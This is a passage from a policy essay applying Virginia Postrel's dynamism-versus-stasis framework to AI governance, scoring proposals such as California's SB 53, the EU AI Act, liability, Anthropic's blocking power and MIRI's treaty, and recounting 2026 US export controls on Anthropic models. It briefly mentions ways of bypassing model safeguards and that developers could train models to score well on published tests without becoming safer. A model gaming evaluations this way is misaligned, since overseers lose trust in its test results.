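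Hayek also thought that a conservative's position depended on the direction society was already moving. Econlib's *Hayek Was Not a Conservative. Here's Why* takes this to mean that the alliance of conservatives and liberals against socialism was coincidental. The same reasoning applies to the alliances Postrel describes. Conservatives joined planners against global markets in the 1990s because markets were causing much of the disruption. If a government tried to remake society with AI, the same conservatives might side with the dynamists.

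### Planners against custom

Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, published in 1998, the same year as Postrel's book, describes the destruction of many customs that a traditionalist would defend. His best-known case is the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted to know how much revenue the crown could take from its woods each year, so they measured the timber and ignored the rest, including the foliage that villagers fed to animals, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, and nearly all the wildlife. Then they redesigned the forests to match the accounts, planting trees of a single species and age in straight rows.

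For nearly a century this was a great success, and foresters elsewhere copied it. But the new forest depended on soil that the old one had built up. Once that soil was exhausted, growth fell steeply and the uniform trees proved much more vulnerable to disease and storms, a result that came to be called *Waldsterben*, German for "forest death".

Scott found the same attitude in city planning. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a discussion of his book, quotes his account of the architect Le Corbusier, who "was visually offended by disarray and confusion" in old cities such as Paris. Scott thought that planning led to disaster when a state with unrestrained power imposed a grand design on a society too weak to resist. Custom can help a society resist. In 1427 officials in Florence tried to register every household for tax and conscription, and Tuscans frustrated them largely by stalling.

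DeLong, a social democrat, wrote in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* that any economist would read Scott's *Seeing Like a State* as the last stage of the Austrian school's long fight against central planning. The introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* makes the same connection, but notes that Scott tried hard to disclaim any affinity with Hayek. He may have done so partly because he blamed large companies as well as states. In his Cato Unbound essay, he argues that the profit motive forces simplifications at least as drastic as those of the Prussian foresters. A traditionalist can therefore object to both Prussian forestry and Wal-Mart for the same reason, that distant organisations make local life more uniform. The economist Donald Boudreaux answered that this uniformity has a large benefit, because standard information lets strangers trade and pass on ideas over long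 distances.

Postrel can fairly reply to Scott's history that reactionaries and technocrats "would have once been bitter enemies", and that it took the dynamism of the late twentieth century to bring them together. She was also objecting to people who want to impose their traditions by law, and many traditionalists do not. The Amish, whom Scott mentions, live by custom and do without telephones, but they don't ask anyone else to do the same, so a dynamist has no quarrel with them. On this reading, Kass is a stasist about cloning, but Boyd and his council are not stasists about AI unless they propose a law.

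### What the reviewers said

Some of the book's first readers doubted that its second camp was a single group. Kirkus Reviews (1998) thought that Postrel was "onto something" but asked whether anybody could divide a complex world so neatly. It also complained that she restated her thesis without engaging the people who would challenge it. That complaint is partly unfair, since she quotes her opponents at length. But she does so mainly to show what they have in common, and she seldom asks whether one of them might be right about a particular danger.

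James Ceaser, in the Washington Examiner review, predicted that American parties would not divide into stasists and dynamists within a decade. He expected them to keep arguing about justice, and thought a hostile foreign power was more likely than stasists to cause the country's problems. The attacks of September 2001 made this look prescient. He also observed that a libertarian values liberty for its own sake, whereas Postrel seemed to value it for the progress it brings. If he is right, a dynamist might not object to a restriction shown to produce more progress.

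The deepest objection comes from a friendlier review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Enemies of the Stasis* calls dynamism and stasis "instrumental, not primary, variables". People welcome change when they expect it to serve their core values and resist it when they expect the opposite. After the Second World War, the American left was optimistic because it believed the future would go its way, while conservatives worried. When the country grew sceptical of central planning again, the left lost that confidence and turned against change. If this is true, almost anyone may favour stasis when they expect change to threaten their values.

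Later events fit the reviewer's theory quite well. In a 2012 column reproduced by TechFreedom, the conservative writer George Will praised Postrel but fitted her categories back into the left-right divide, with progressives craving stasis and conservatives welcoming the market's "perpetual churning". By 2026 religious conservatives were among the leading critics of AI. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* remarks that the American Enterprise Institute's new council is closer to the conservative position on stem cells than to the one on fossil fuels. Many of the same people have held both positions, so a general fear of change would not explain why they worry about stem cell research and AI but not about fossil fuels.

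### Who has joined whom over AI

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans for a conference so secret that none of them knew who else was coming. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), they included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, supporters of Donald Trump, and progressives who had tried to draft Bernie Sanders for president. In March the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, published the result as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Postrel could easily have used the meeting as an example in her book.

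The meeting shows that these people have a common opponent. They share an outlook only if they would also want similar things once that opponent was gone. A union leader who wants members to keep their jobs might be content with a contract that guarantees those jobs, but a bishop who thinks that machines are displacing human relationships would still be unhappy.

An earlier statement, from October 2025, shows how careful wording can hold such a group together. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A planner would write the first condition, because experts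 decide when it has been met. The second lets the public keep refusing for any reason, including repugnance. The signatories can stay united while neither condition is met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still said no, some signatories would want to go ahead and others would not.

The Senate vote of July 2025 is weaker evidence of a shared outlook than it looks. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the effort, wanted to protect state laws such as Tennessee's, which covers AI imitations of musicians' voices. But even Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose, so the total is a poor guide to what senators believed. Leaving states free to experiment with their own laws is also not stasist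 in itself. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) records that Trump tried to impose much the same rule by executive order that December.

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have backed a moratorium on data centres. Compact treats the moratorium as a left-wing expression of the gut reaction that Kass defended, and complains that progressive critics of AI rarely explain what they think is wrong. Many supporters probably have a simpler motive. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and neighbours worry about their bills. By March 2026 Trump's own plan included measures against spikes in electricity rates, although he wanted the centres built quickly. Someone who would drop her objection if the company paid for its own power is complaining about a cost, and need not have any view about whether the future should be open.

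The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, comes closer to the merger that Postrel described. It wants government policies to protect people's ties to family, church and fellow citizens from AI, and it describes the government's role as protecting liberty "by establishing order". This combines a traditionalist aim with a technocratic method. But some conservatives fear AI because it seems technocratic. Compact quotes Dean Ball, discussing the possibility that AI could one day take over the main functions of the state, as saying that the conservative in him "is skeptical of top-down projects to remake the world", including libertarian ones.

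Polls of the general public make these motives even harder to tell apart. Dispatches reports that a large majority of Americans consistently say they are nervous about AI, but that this has not turned into widespread, organised opposition, and that people still give the technology their schoolwork, shopping and medical records. A nervous person may be thinking of a lost job, a fake video or the end of the world. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who want AI to slow down whether they would change their minds if experts showed that it was safe.

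Research on wider political attitudes gives Postrel some support. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto used surveys from 99 countries to test whether cultural and economic conservatism go together. They found the opposite pattern more often, with culturally traditional people tending to want more economic protection from the government. This looks rather like a stasist public that wants protection from both cultural and economic change. But it is only indirect evidence about technology, because a voter who wants a secure pension and a traditional family may not want experts to decide which inventions to allow.

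### What would change their minds

Grouping planners and traditionalists together works best for predicting who will oppose a new technology this year and what means they will use. It explains why traditionalists turn to safety agencies, as they did over breast implants, and why an agency set up to manage change can end up preventing it. A dynamist designing an AI regulator should expect people with quite different aims to try to use it.

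Postrel's category works badly once the facts change, as the cloning debate shows. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that President Clinton had asked to report on the subject, recommended a federal law against creating a child by cloning. Kass wanted a law too, so Postrel's category fits them both on that point. But the commission's agreed reason was that the technique was not yet safe. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. The commission therefore wanted the ban to expire after three to five years, so that Congress could look at the evidence again. Kass thought this was a disaster, since it meant that the panel had no agreed objection to safe cloning. If all 277 attempts had produced lambs that lived, the commission would have lost its agreed reason for a ban, but Kass would still have had his.

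This difference also matters for AI. Better safety tests could satisfy a planner who worries about cyberattacks, but they would not satisfy Boyd, whose pastor's sermon posed no safety risk. A critic who treats both as afraid of the future will offer each the wrong reassurance.

The stasis category can also group people who would disagree about a policy. Suppose a government offered every school in the country the same AI tutor, after large trials had shown that children learned more from it. A technocrat would have a good reason to support this, but Boyd and Postrel would probably both oppose it. Boyd would probably ask what would happen to the teachers, and to children who no longer had to struggle with a problem, and Postrel how anyone could discover a better tutor once every school was using this one.

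## Whether firm limits on dangerous AI can be dynamist rules

Postrel approved of at least one absolute prohibition. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, an extract from her book's chapter on rules, she remarks that the Luddites failed partly because the British authorities enforced the law against their violence. The law set a firm limit, so nobody had to judge whether a particular attack did some good. It also protected experiments, because mill owners could try new machines with less fear that someone would wreck them. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want a firm limit on building or releasing the most dangerous systems. A dynamist could accept one if it worked more like the law against machine-breaking than like a licensing office.

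### Postrel's five characteristics

Postrel's first characteristic of dynamist rules is that they let people act on their own knowledge. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to take a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, which he said nobody had used since the days of silent films. He refused, and eventually forced officials to promise a new test. Postrel thought hairdressers and their customers would always know more about their own circumstances than a regulator would. She also rejected the lawyer Philip Howard's proposal to let officials use their common sense, since the New York officials thought their test was common sense.

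Second, rules should apply to simple units and let people combine them freely. A shipping container moves from train to truck to ship the same way whether it holds chainsaws or Barbie dolls. Similarly, the internet's basic protocols handle packets the same way whatever data they contain, which is why the network could later support uses its designers never imagined.

Third, people should be able to make commitments that others can believe. The economist Hernando de Soto, writing about Peru, imagined owning a button-making machine and having a friend who knew the buyers. They could agree to split the proceeds 60-40, but they would have no way to enforce the deal over the years, so the friend would instead go into business with a relative who makes worse buttons.

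Fourth, rules should protect criticism and competition, and anyone who experiments should bear the consequences of failure. A rival's product can serve as criticism. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. Toyota beat that after six months and eventually got down to three minutes, which forced American carmakers to rethink their production.

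Finally, narrower systems of rules should be able to compete inside the general framework. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were fighting over the best spots and running out of fish. After more than a decade of experiments, their cooperative settled on a strict rota that gives each boat two turns a year at every site. National law allowed such arrangements but did not prescribe this one. Postrel did not object to the rota's strictness, because the fishers who had to follow it had made it, and another port could adopt different rules.

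That last characteristic is awkward for anyone who wants a limit on catastrophic AI. If one port manages its fish badly, the others survive and can learn from it, but if one country builds an AI system that kills everybody, other countries' better rules don't help. The limit therefore has to be part of the outermost framework, which nobody can leave and where Postrel wanted rules to be most general.

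### General rules and commands

Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that nothing distinguishes a free country more clearly than a government that keeps to "rules fixed and announced beforehand". In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), in a passage reproduced on the Cafe Hayek blog (DBx, 2024), he contrasted general laws with commands, which tell a particular person what to do. People who obey general laws are "not subject to another man's will", he argued, because the lawmaker did not know which particular cases the law would apply to, and the judge has no choice about the conclusion.

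Suppose a law bans building within fifty metres of a river. The owner of a riverside field can read it and plan accordingly. If the mayor instead decides each application on its merits, he may well allow more houses, but the owner has to find out what he likes. By Hayek's test, the fixed limit leaves her freer, even though case-by-case judgement sounds flexible and therefore dynamist.

Passing this test is not enough, though. A law forbidding everyone to print books would be general, public and permanent, but it would fail Postrel's list because it would suppress criticism. In her book, quoted in Cafe Hayek (2021), Postrel says that reactionaries want rules to "ban change" and technocrats want rules to "control outcomes". A dynamist limit has to avoid both, so it must leave people free to try nearly everything they might want to, including arguing against the limit.

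### Toner's use of the list

Toner matches several AI policies to the five characteristics of dynamist rules. Transparency and whistleblower protections give people information to act on, help them hold companies to their promises and supply critics with evidence. Third-party audits make commitments more credible, and she suggests they could also count as a narrower framework inside a general one. Open models let outsiders use, test and study the technology, although she wants some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. She also favours speeding up protective technology, but cannot easily match it to any of the five characteristics.

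These policies are easy cases because, apart from adding friction, they wouldn't stop anyone from doing anything. She also matches no policy to the second characteristic, simple units. The best candidate for such a unit is probably the arithmetic operation. A rule that counts the operations used to train a model applies to a unit as generic as a shipping container, and no official has to judge what the model is for. But a rule based on a generic unit can still do harm, as a law allowing only ten containers on each ship would by ruining most trade.

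### The case for a narrow prohibition

A law could forbid anyone to release a model that, on a published test, gives untrained volunteers a working method for making smallpox. A company could run the test itself to find out whether its model is allowed. It would need no permit, so it wouldn't matter whether officials liked the company or its politics. Every other use would stay open, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. Lawmakers would have to know only one outcome to prevent, far less than a planner or a licensing office has to know.

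Such a law would also help companies make commitments. A developer might be willing to hold back a dangerous model but expect a rival to release one anyway. If the same limit binds both, each can rely on the other, which de Soto's button-makers could not do.

Fixing the limit in advance also accounts for how risk adds up across cases, which weighing each case separately can miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 risky trials, an official who judged them one at a time could reasonably approve every one, even though the society would probably not survive them all.

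A narrow, published and stable prohibition can be a dynamist rule, at least in principle, but writing one is much harder for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

### How limits go wrong

A law can define its limit by the harm or by something easier to measure. The smallpox test uses the harm, but experts will argue about who counts as untrained and what counts as a working method. Training operations are easier to count, but the danger implied by a given count changes over time. Suppose lawmakers ban training runs above 10^25 operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then in a little over three years a run of 10^24 operations will produce a model as capable as a 10^25 run does today. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, that will take about two years. Lawmakers can leave the threshold alone and let it become ineffective, or keep lowering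 it and lose the stability that made it attractive.

Definitions also tend to broaden. An official who must prevent a disaster will be blamed for a gap in the rules, but hardly anyone will blame him for an experiment that never happened, so he has good reason to read every term broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft would restrict research into training methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". A cautious official could apply that phrase to almost any improvement in general-purpose AI.

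Enforcement is another difficulty. Unlike a murder, which leaves a body, a forbidden training run may leave nothing for outsiders to see until somebody uses the model. Inspectors therefore have to watch people who have done nothing wrong, and a lower limit means watching more of them. MIRI would move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own it.

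The 16-chip line has a technical basis. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 needs about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the point at which MIRI would ban all training, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring would begin. As training methods improve, smaller clusters become dangerous and the line has to fall. Since an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, the line wouldn't have to fall far before inspectors had reason to check people's homes.

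One way to avoid this is to stop the methods from improving, which MIRI also proposes. Its treaty would restrict research into more efficient chips and into training spread across many sites. MIRI cites the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, which treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it existed. Restricting research makes sense if the limit has to last, but it stops people from finding things out, which the law against machine-breaking never did. It might even stop them from learning that the limit was unnecessary. MIRI would still allow research that does not bring superintelligence closer, along with narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, but somebody would have to decide which projects qualified.

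These difficulties grow as more people become able to break the rule. Toner made the same objection to nonproliferation. A firm limit on AI may therefore start out dynamist and become stasist even if its purpose stays the same.

### Five designs

The scores below are judgements. A 2 means the design fits one of Postrel's characteristics, a 1 means it partly fits, and a 0 means it conflicts. The last column is separate from Postrel's characteristics and covers whether the design could prevent an irrecoverable failure.

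| Design | Own knowledge | Simple units | Commitments | Criticism and competition | Competing rules inside | Total | Could it prevent irrecoverable failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act's prohibited practices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | No |
| Liability after harm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Weakly |
| Anthropic's blocking power, with safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Partly |
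| MIRI's draft treaty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes, if countries obey it |

**SB 53.** California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It gets a 2 for own knowledge because each company chooses its own tests. The law bars no model, but it gets only a 1 for simple units because its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, and Postrel wanted basic rules that do not distinguish rich from poor. It also gets a 1 for commitments, because the state can fine a company for breaking its published safety plan but the company can rewrite the plan. Outsiders can criticise what companies publish, and the law protects whistleblowers, so it gets a 2 for criticism. It gets another 2 for nested rules because each company's plan is a narrower set of rules inside the law.

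SB 53 scores well as a dynamist rule partly because it requires little of companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states' strictest proposals for frontier AI failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Under SB 53, a company could frankly report that its model poses a terrible risk and then release the model.

**The EU's prohibitions.** Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned a short list of uses, including some kinds of "social scoring" and, with exceptions for medicine and safety, software that reads employees' emotions at work. A company can check the list without asking anyone's permission, so own knowledge gets a 2. Simple units gets a 1 because the list names particular combinations of technology and setting, much as a zoning code keeps offices out of homes. The list is stable and the fines are large, but terms such as "significant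 harm" are vague, so commitments gets a 1. Criticism and competition gets a 2 because the bans leave rivals free to compete in almost everything, and limits on police face recognition help protect protesters. The last score is 1 because one list covers the whole EU and no member state can opt out, though companies can write stricter rules of their own.

A real prohibition can therefore score nearly as well as a disclosure law. But this one was not meant to prevent an AI takeover, and a laboratory could train a superintelligence without breaking it.

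**Liability.** If injured people can sue after harm, each developer decides which precautions to take, and the same law applies to everybody. Liability therefore scores 2 on own knowledge and 2 on simple units. It scores only 1 on commitments, because nobody knows in advance what a court will call reasonable care, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The fourth score is 2, because a developer whose experiment fails must pay for it, much as Postrel wanted, and critics can test the evidence in court. The last score is also 2, because insurers and trade bodies can compete to write more detailed standards. But, as Bostrom's argument about liability implies, there may be no courts left after the worst failure.

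Anthropic has proposed a limited government power to block AI releases. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that unsafe models should have their release "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to aviation testing, and notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's rival proposal could not block anything. Anthropic (2026) gives several options for this power. The proposal's duties would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the evaluator or the company itself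 of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not rely on its own opinion of the risk, and it might have to sue.

With all those safeguards, the plan scores 1 for letting developers act on their own knowledge, because they still design their own tests but someone else's judgement can stop a release. The thresholds also score 1, because they count operations but add revenue and spending. Commitments score 1 because the violations are public and courts can review them, although an agency would reconsider at least once a year which developers to cover. Criticism and competition score 1 because evaluators could publish their disagreements, but a ban would keep a competing product from customers. The plan scores 2 on the last criterion because evaluators compete and states have room to pass their own laws. Without the safeguards, it would probably lose a point for commitments and another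 for criticism. Even with them, the agency is barred from judging models but can still judge their evaluators, so it could disqualify those whose conclusions it disliked.

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs of 10^24 operations. MIRI estimates that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed ten times that by 2025. Even runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so the treaty scores 0 on letting people act on their own knowledge. It scores 1 on generic units because its thresholds apply to them but cap how many anyone may combine. The treaty does best on commitments, since short-notice inspections and a year's notice of withdrawal would help two rivals believe each other. It still scores only 1 there, because its technical body could change most definitions and its director could alter key thresholds for thirty days without approval.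 It scores 0 on criticism because, although it protects whistleblowers, it bans some research and keeps the results of its own model tests secret by default. It also scores 0 on competing rules because it is meant to be a single regime for the whole world.

The treaty is meant to be temporary. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until people had worked out how to make it safe, which might take decades.

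The one-point gaps between the other designs mean little, and Postrel never says in her book that the five characteristics deserve equal weight. The treaty would still score low overall after most changes to the individual scores or the weights. It is also the design most directly aimed at preventing irrecoverable failure. Somebody who thought such a failure likely could agree that the treaty is stasist and still support it, because people have to survive to benefit from dynamism.

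### The American episode of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it was dangerously good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House began drafting an order in response (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled that version, saying it could hurt American competitiveness.

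On June 2 Trump signed a softer order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners got it. Under one clause, "nothing in this section" authorised mandatory licensing. David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, had pushed for that clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

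Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. The company disabled both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. It said these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

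According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

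Then, on June 26, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, after showing the government its plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). About a week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general launch.

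The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but would not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

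### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner makes the argument most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A licensing office sets a standard and decides who may use a product early and when the public may have it. By August the administration had done all three for frontier models, without a law from Congress. Companies could in theory refuse to cooperate, but they had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also imagines how a president could abuse the system, for example by secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats.

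Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The clause says only that one section of the order does not create a licensing power. It doesn't stop officials from using a power they already have under another law. Sacks won a promise about the order, and the Commerce Department then used export controls to much the same effect as licensing. For 18 days the licence requirement was formal rather than de facto, since the letter of June 30 told Anthropic that an export licence was "no longer required".

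There are reasons to be cautious about the label. The two restrictions were short, and Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration has also not claimed a general power to license models. Just Security argued in a separate article that courts would quickly stop the administration from creating a permit system without a plausible statutory basis. But a company may comply rather than delay a product launch for a lawsuit, even one it would win.

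### Discretion and a published limit

If Congress had instead passed a law in March banning the release of any model that can break into a standard test network without human help, Anthropic could have run the test before launching Fable 5 and known whether the launch was allowed. In fact, it learned that the government objected from a private order after the release. OpenAI sensibly asked first, as the owner of the riverside field would if the mayor decided each application. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. On commitments, this system does worse than MIRI's treaty, whose thresholds anybody can look up.

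Discretion lets the government respond to risks that lawmakers didn't foresee. Its worry about Anthropic's models apparently concerned tricks for evading their safeguards, which a law written in March might not have covered. Secrecy can also be useful, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. But neither advantage requires the whole procedure to be secret. The government could withhold the test questions and still publish what it tests for and how developers can appeal, as exam boards do.

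A law could let the government act quickly and still limit its power to do so. Anthropic suggests that an agency facing an imminent catastrophe might impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Conner also wants a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Under either plan, the government could have stopped Fable 5 within a day, but it would have had to explain its reasons to a judge.

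### Where it stood in December 2026

On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that had no legal force but was described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In mid-October the August framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

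The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the president's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

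Toner's list includes outside audits, and these deadlines are at least public. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company preparing a new model for January can look up the deadline for hiring an auditor, but the government's test for whether a model counts as dangerous is classified.

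## What earlier technologies show about trial and error

Lawmakers have to write a firm limit before they have seen the failure they want to prevent. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that societies that depend on such foresight usually end up less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), published ten years before Postrel's book, he compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing harms, with resilience, which means coping with harms as they happen and learning from them. A flood wall is a form of anticipation, and it works only against floods up to its own height. Savings, good roads and trained crews provide resilience, and they help after a flood, a fire or an epidemic.

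Wildavsky preferred resilience partly because it goes with economic growth, and richer people live longer. In an Econlib article on risk, he and Adam Wildavsky quote an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income does as much for a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as removing every hazard from his workplace. Costly precautions can therefore do harm by making people poorer. He also argued for a "rule of sacrifice", that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A government that rescues every large company in trouble leaves the economy less able to adapt.

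Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, agreed with most of this but thought the link between wealth and health was weaker among rich places. For example, Utah was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer.

According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. If they lacked either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience, because a badly aimed precaution might do more harm than good.

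This test is based on knowledge and leaves out the size of the harm, which is odd because Wildavsky had considered size in earlier work. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote within days of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he suggested guarding against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they came. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner had written that people who believe the slightest error could cause a catastrophe need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

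His advice is therefore unclear for a danger that is both irrecoverable and poorly understood, which is how many people see advanced AI. The knowledge test favours resilience, but nobody can bounce back from an irrecoverable failure. The rule of sacrifice does not help either, since it assumes the whole survives when a part fails. Short made a similar objection about the environment, fearing that accumulated damage might pass a threshold beyond which recovery was impossible.

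### Five technologies

Katzman remarked that pessimists might think it was still too early to judge nuclear weapons, genetically engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons. Nearly four decades later, there is much more evidence about all three. The table compares them with civil aviation and the commercial internet, the favourite precedent of Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation.

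| Technology | Were failures recoverable? | Who learned from them? | When did limits arrive? | Could the limits be loosened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial internet | Yes, so far | Programmers and companies, mostly in public | Mostly after commercial use began | Usually |
| Civil aviation | Yes for society, not for the passengers | Investigators, then the whole industry | 1926 in the United States, after many crashes | Often, but sometimes very slowly |
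| Recombinant DNA | Nobody knew at first | The researchers themselves | 1974, before any known accident | Yes, within about four years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, over many decades | Atmospheric scientists, then governments | 1978 in the United States, 1987 by treaty | Only for a few essential uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Not after a full-scale war, perhaps | Armed forces, often in secret | From 1963 by treaty | Yes, perhaps too easily |

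The internet fits Wildavsky's theory best. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of control to roughly 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those connected. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre counted six security incidents that year and 137,529 in 2003. An official in 1988 would have failed to predict most of the 2003 attacks, but people could usually clean the infected machines, publish a fix and carry on.

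The worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT. Much of this improvement came from studying accidents, and some came from studying near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, which has since collected more than two million reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

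Aviation is a poor precedent for permissionless innovation, because a manufacturer needs a certificate before its aircraft can carry passengers. The industry learned by trial and error inside a licensing system. Regulators also relaxed some limits as evidence came in. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. As engines became more reliable, regulators extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, which let airlines fly smaller jets across the Atlantic. But the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land dates from 1973, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025.

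Regulators also don't always act on what they learn. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people.

Biologists set limits on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced from different organisms, before anyone had been hurt. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists called for a voluntary halt to the most worrying experiments. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to replace the halt with safety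 precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger in a high-security laboratory and found that virus DNA carried by bacteria was far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

This history counts against the idea that early limits always become permanent. It also fits badly with the claim in the title of a Wildavsky essay that in regulating biotechnology "only the extremes can be correct", since the NIH started strict and then loosened its rules. But the circumstances were favourable, because the field was small, most of its members relied on federal grants, and the rules allowed the experiments that could show whether the rules were necessary. It is also hard to credit the limits with preventing harm,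 because the danger was probably slight all along. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

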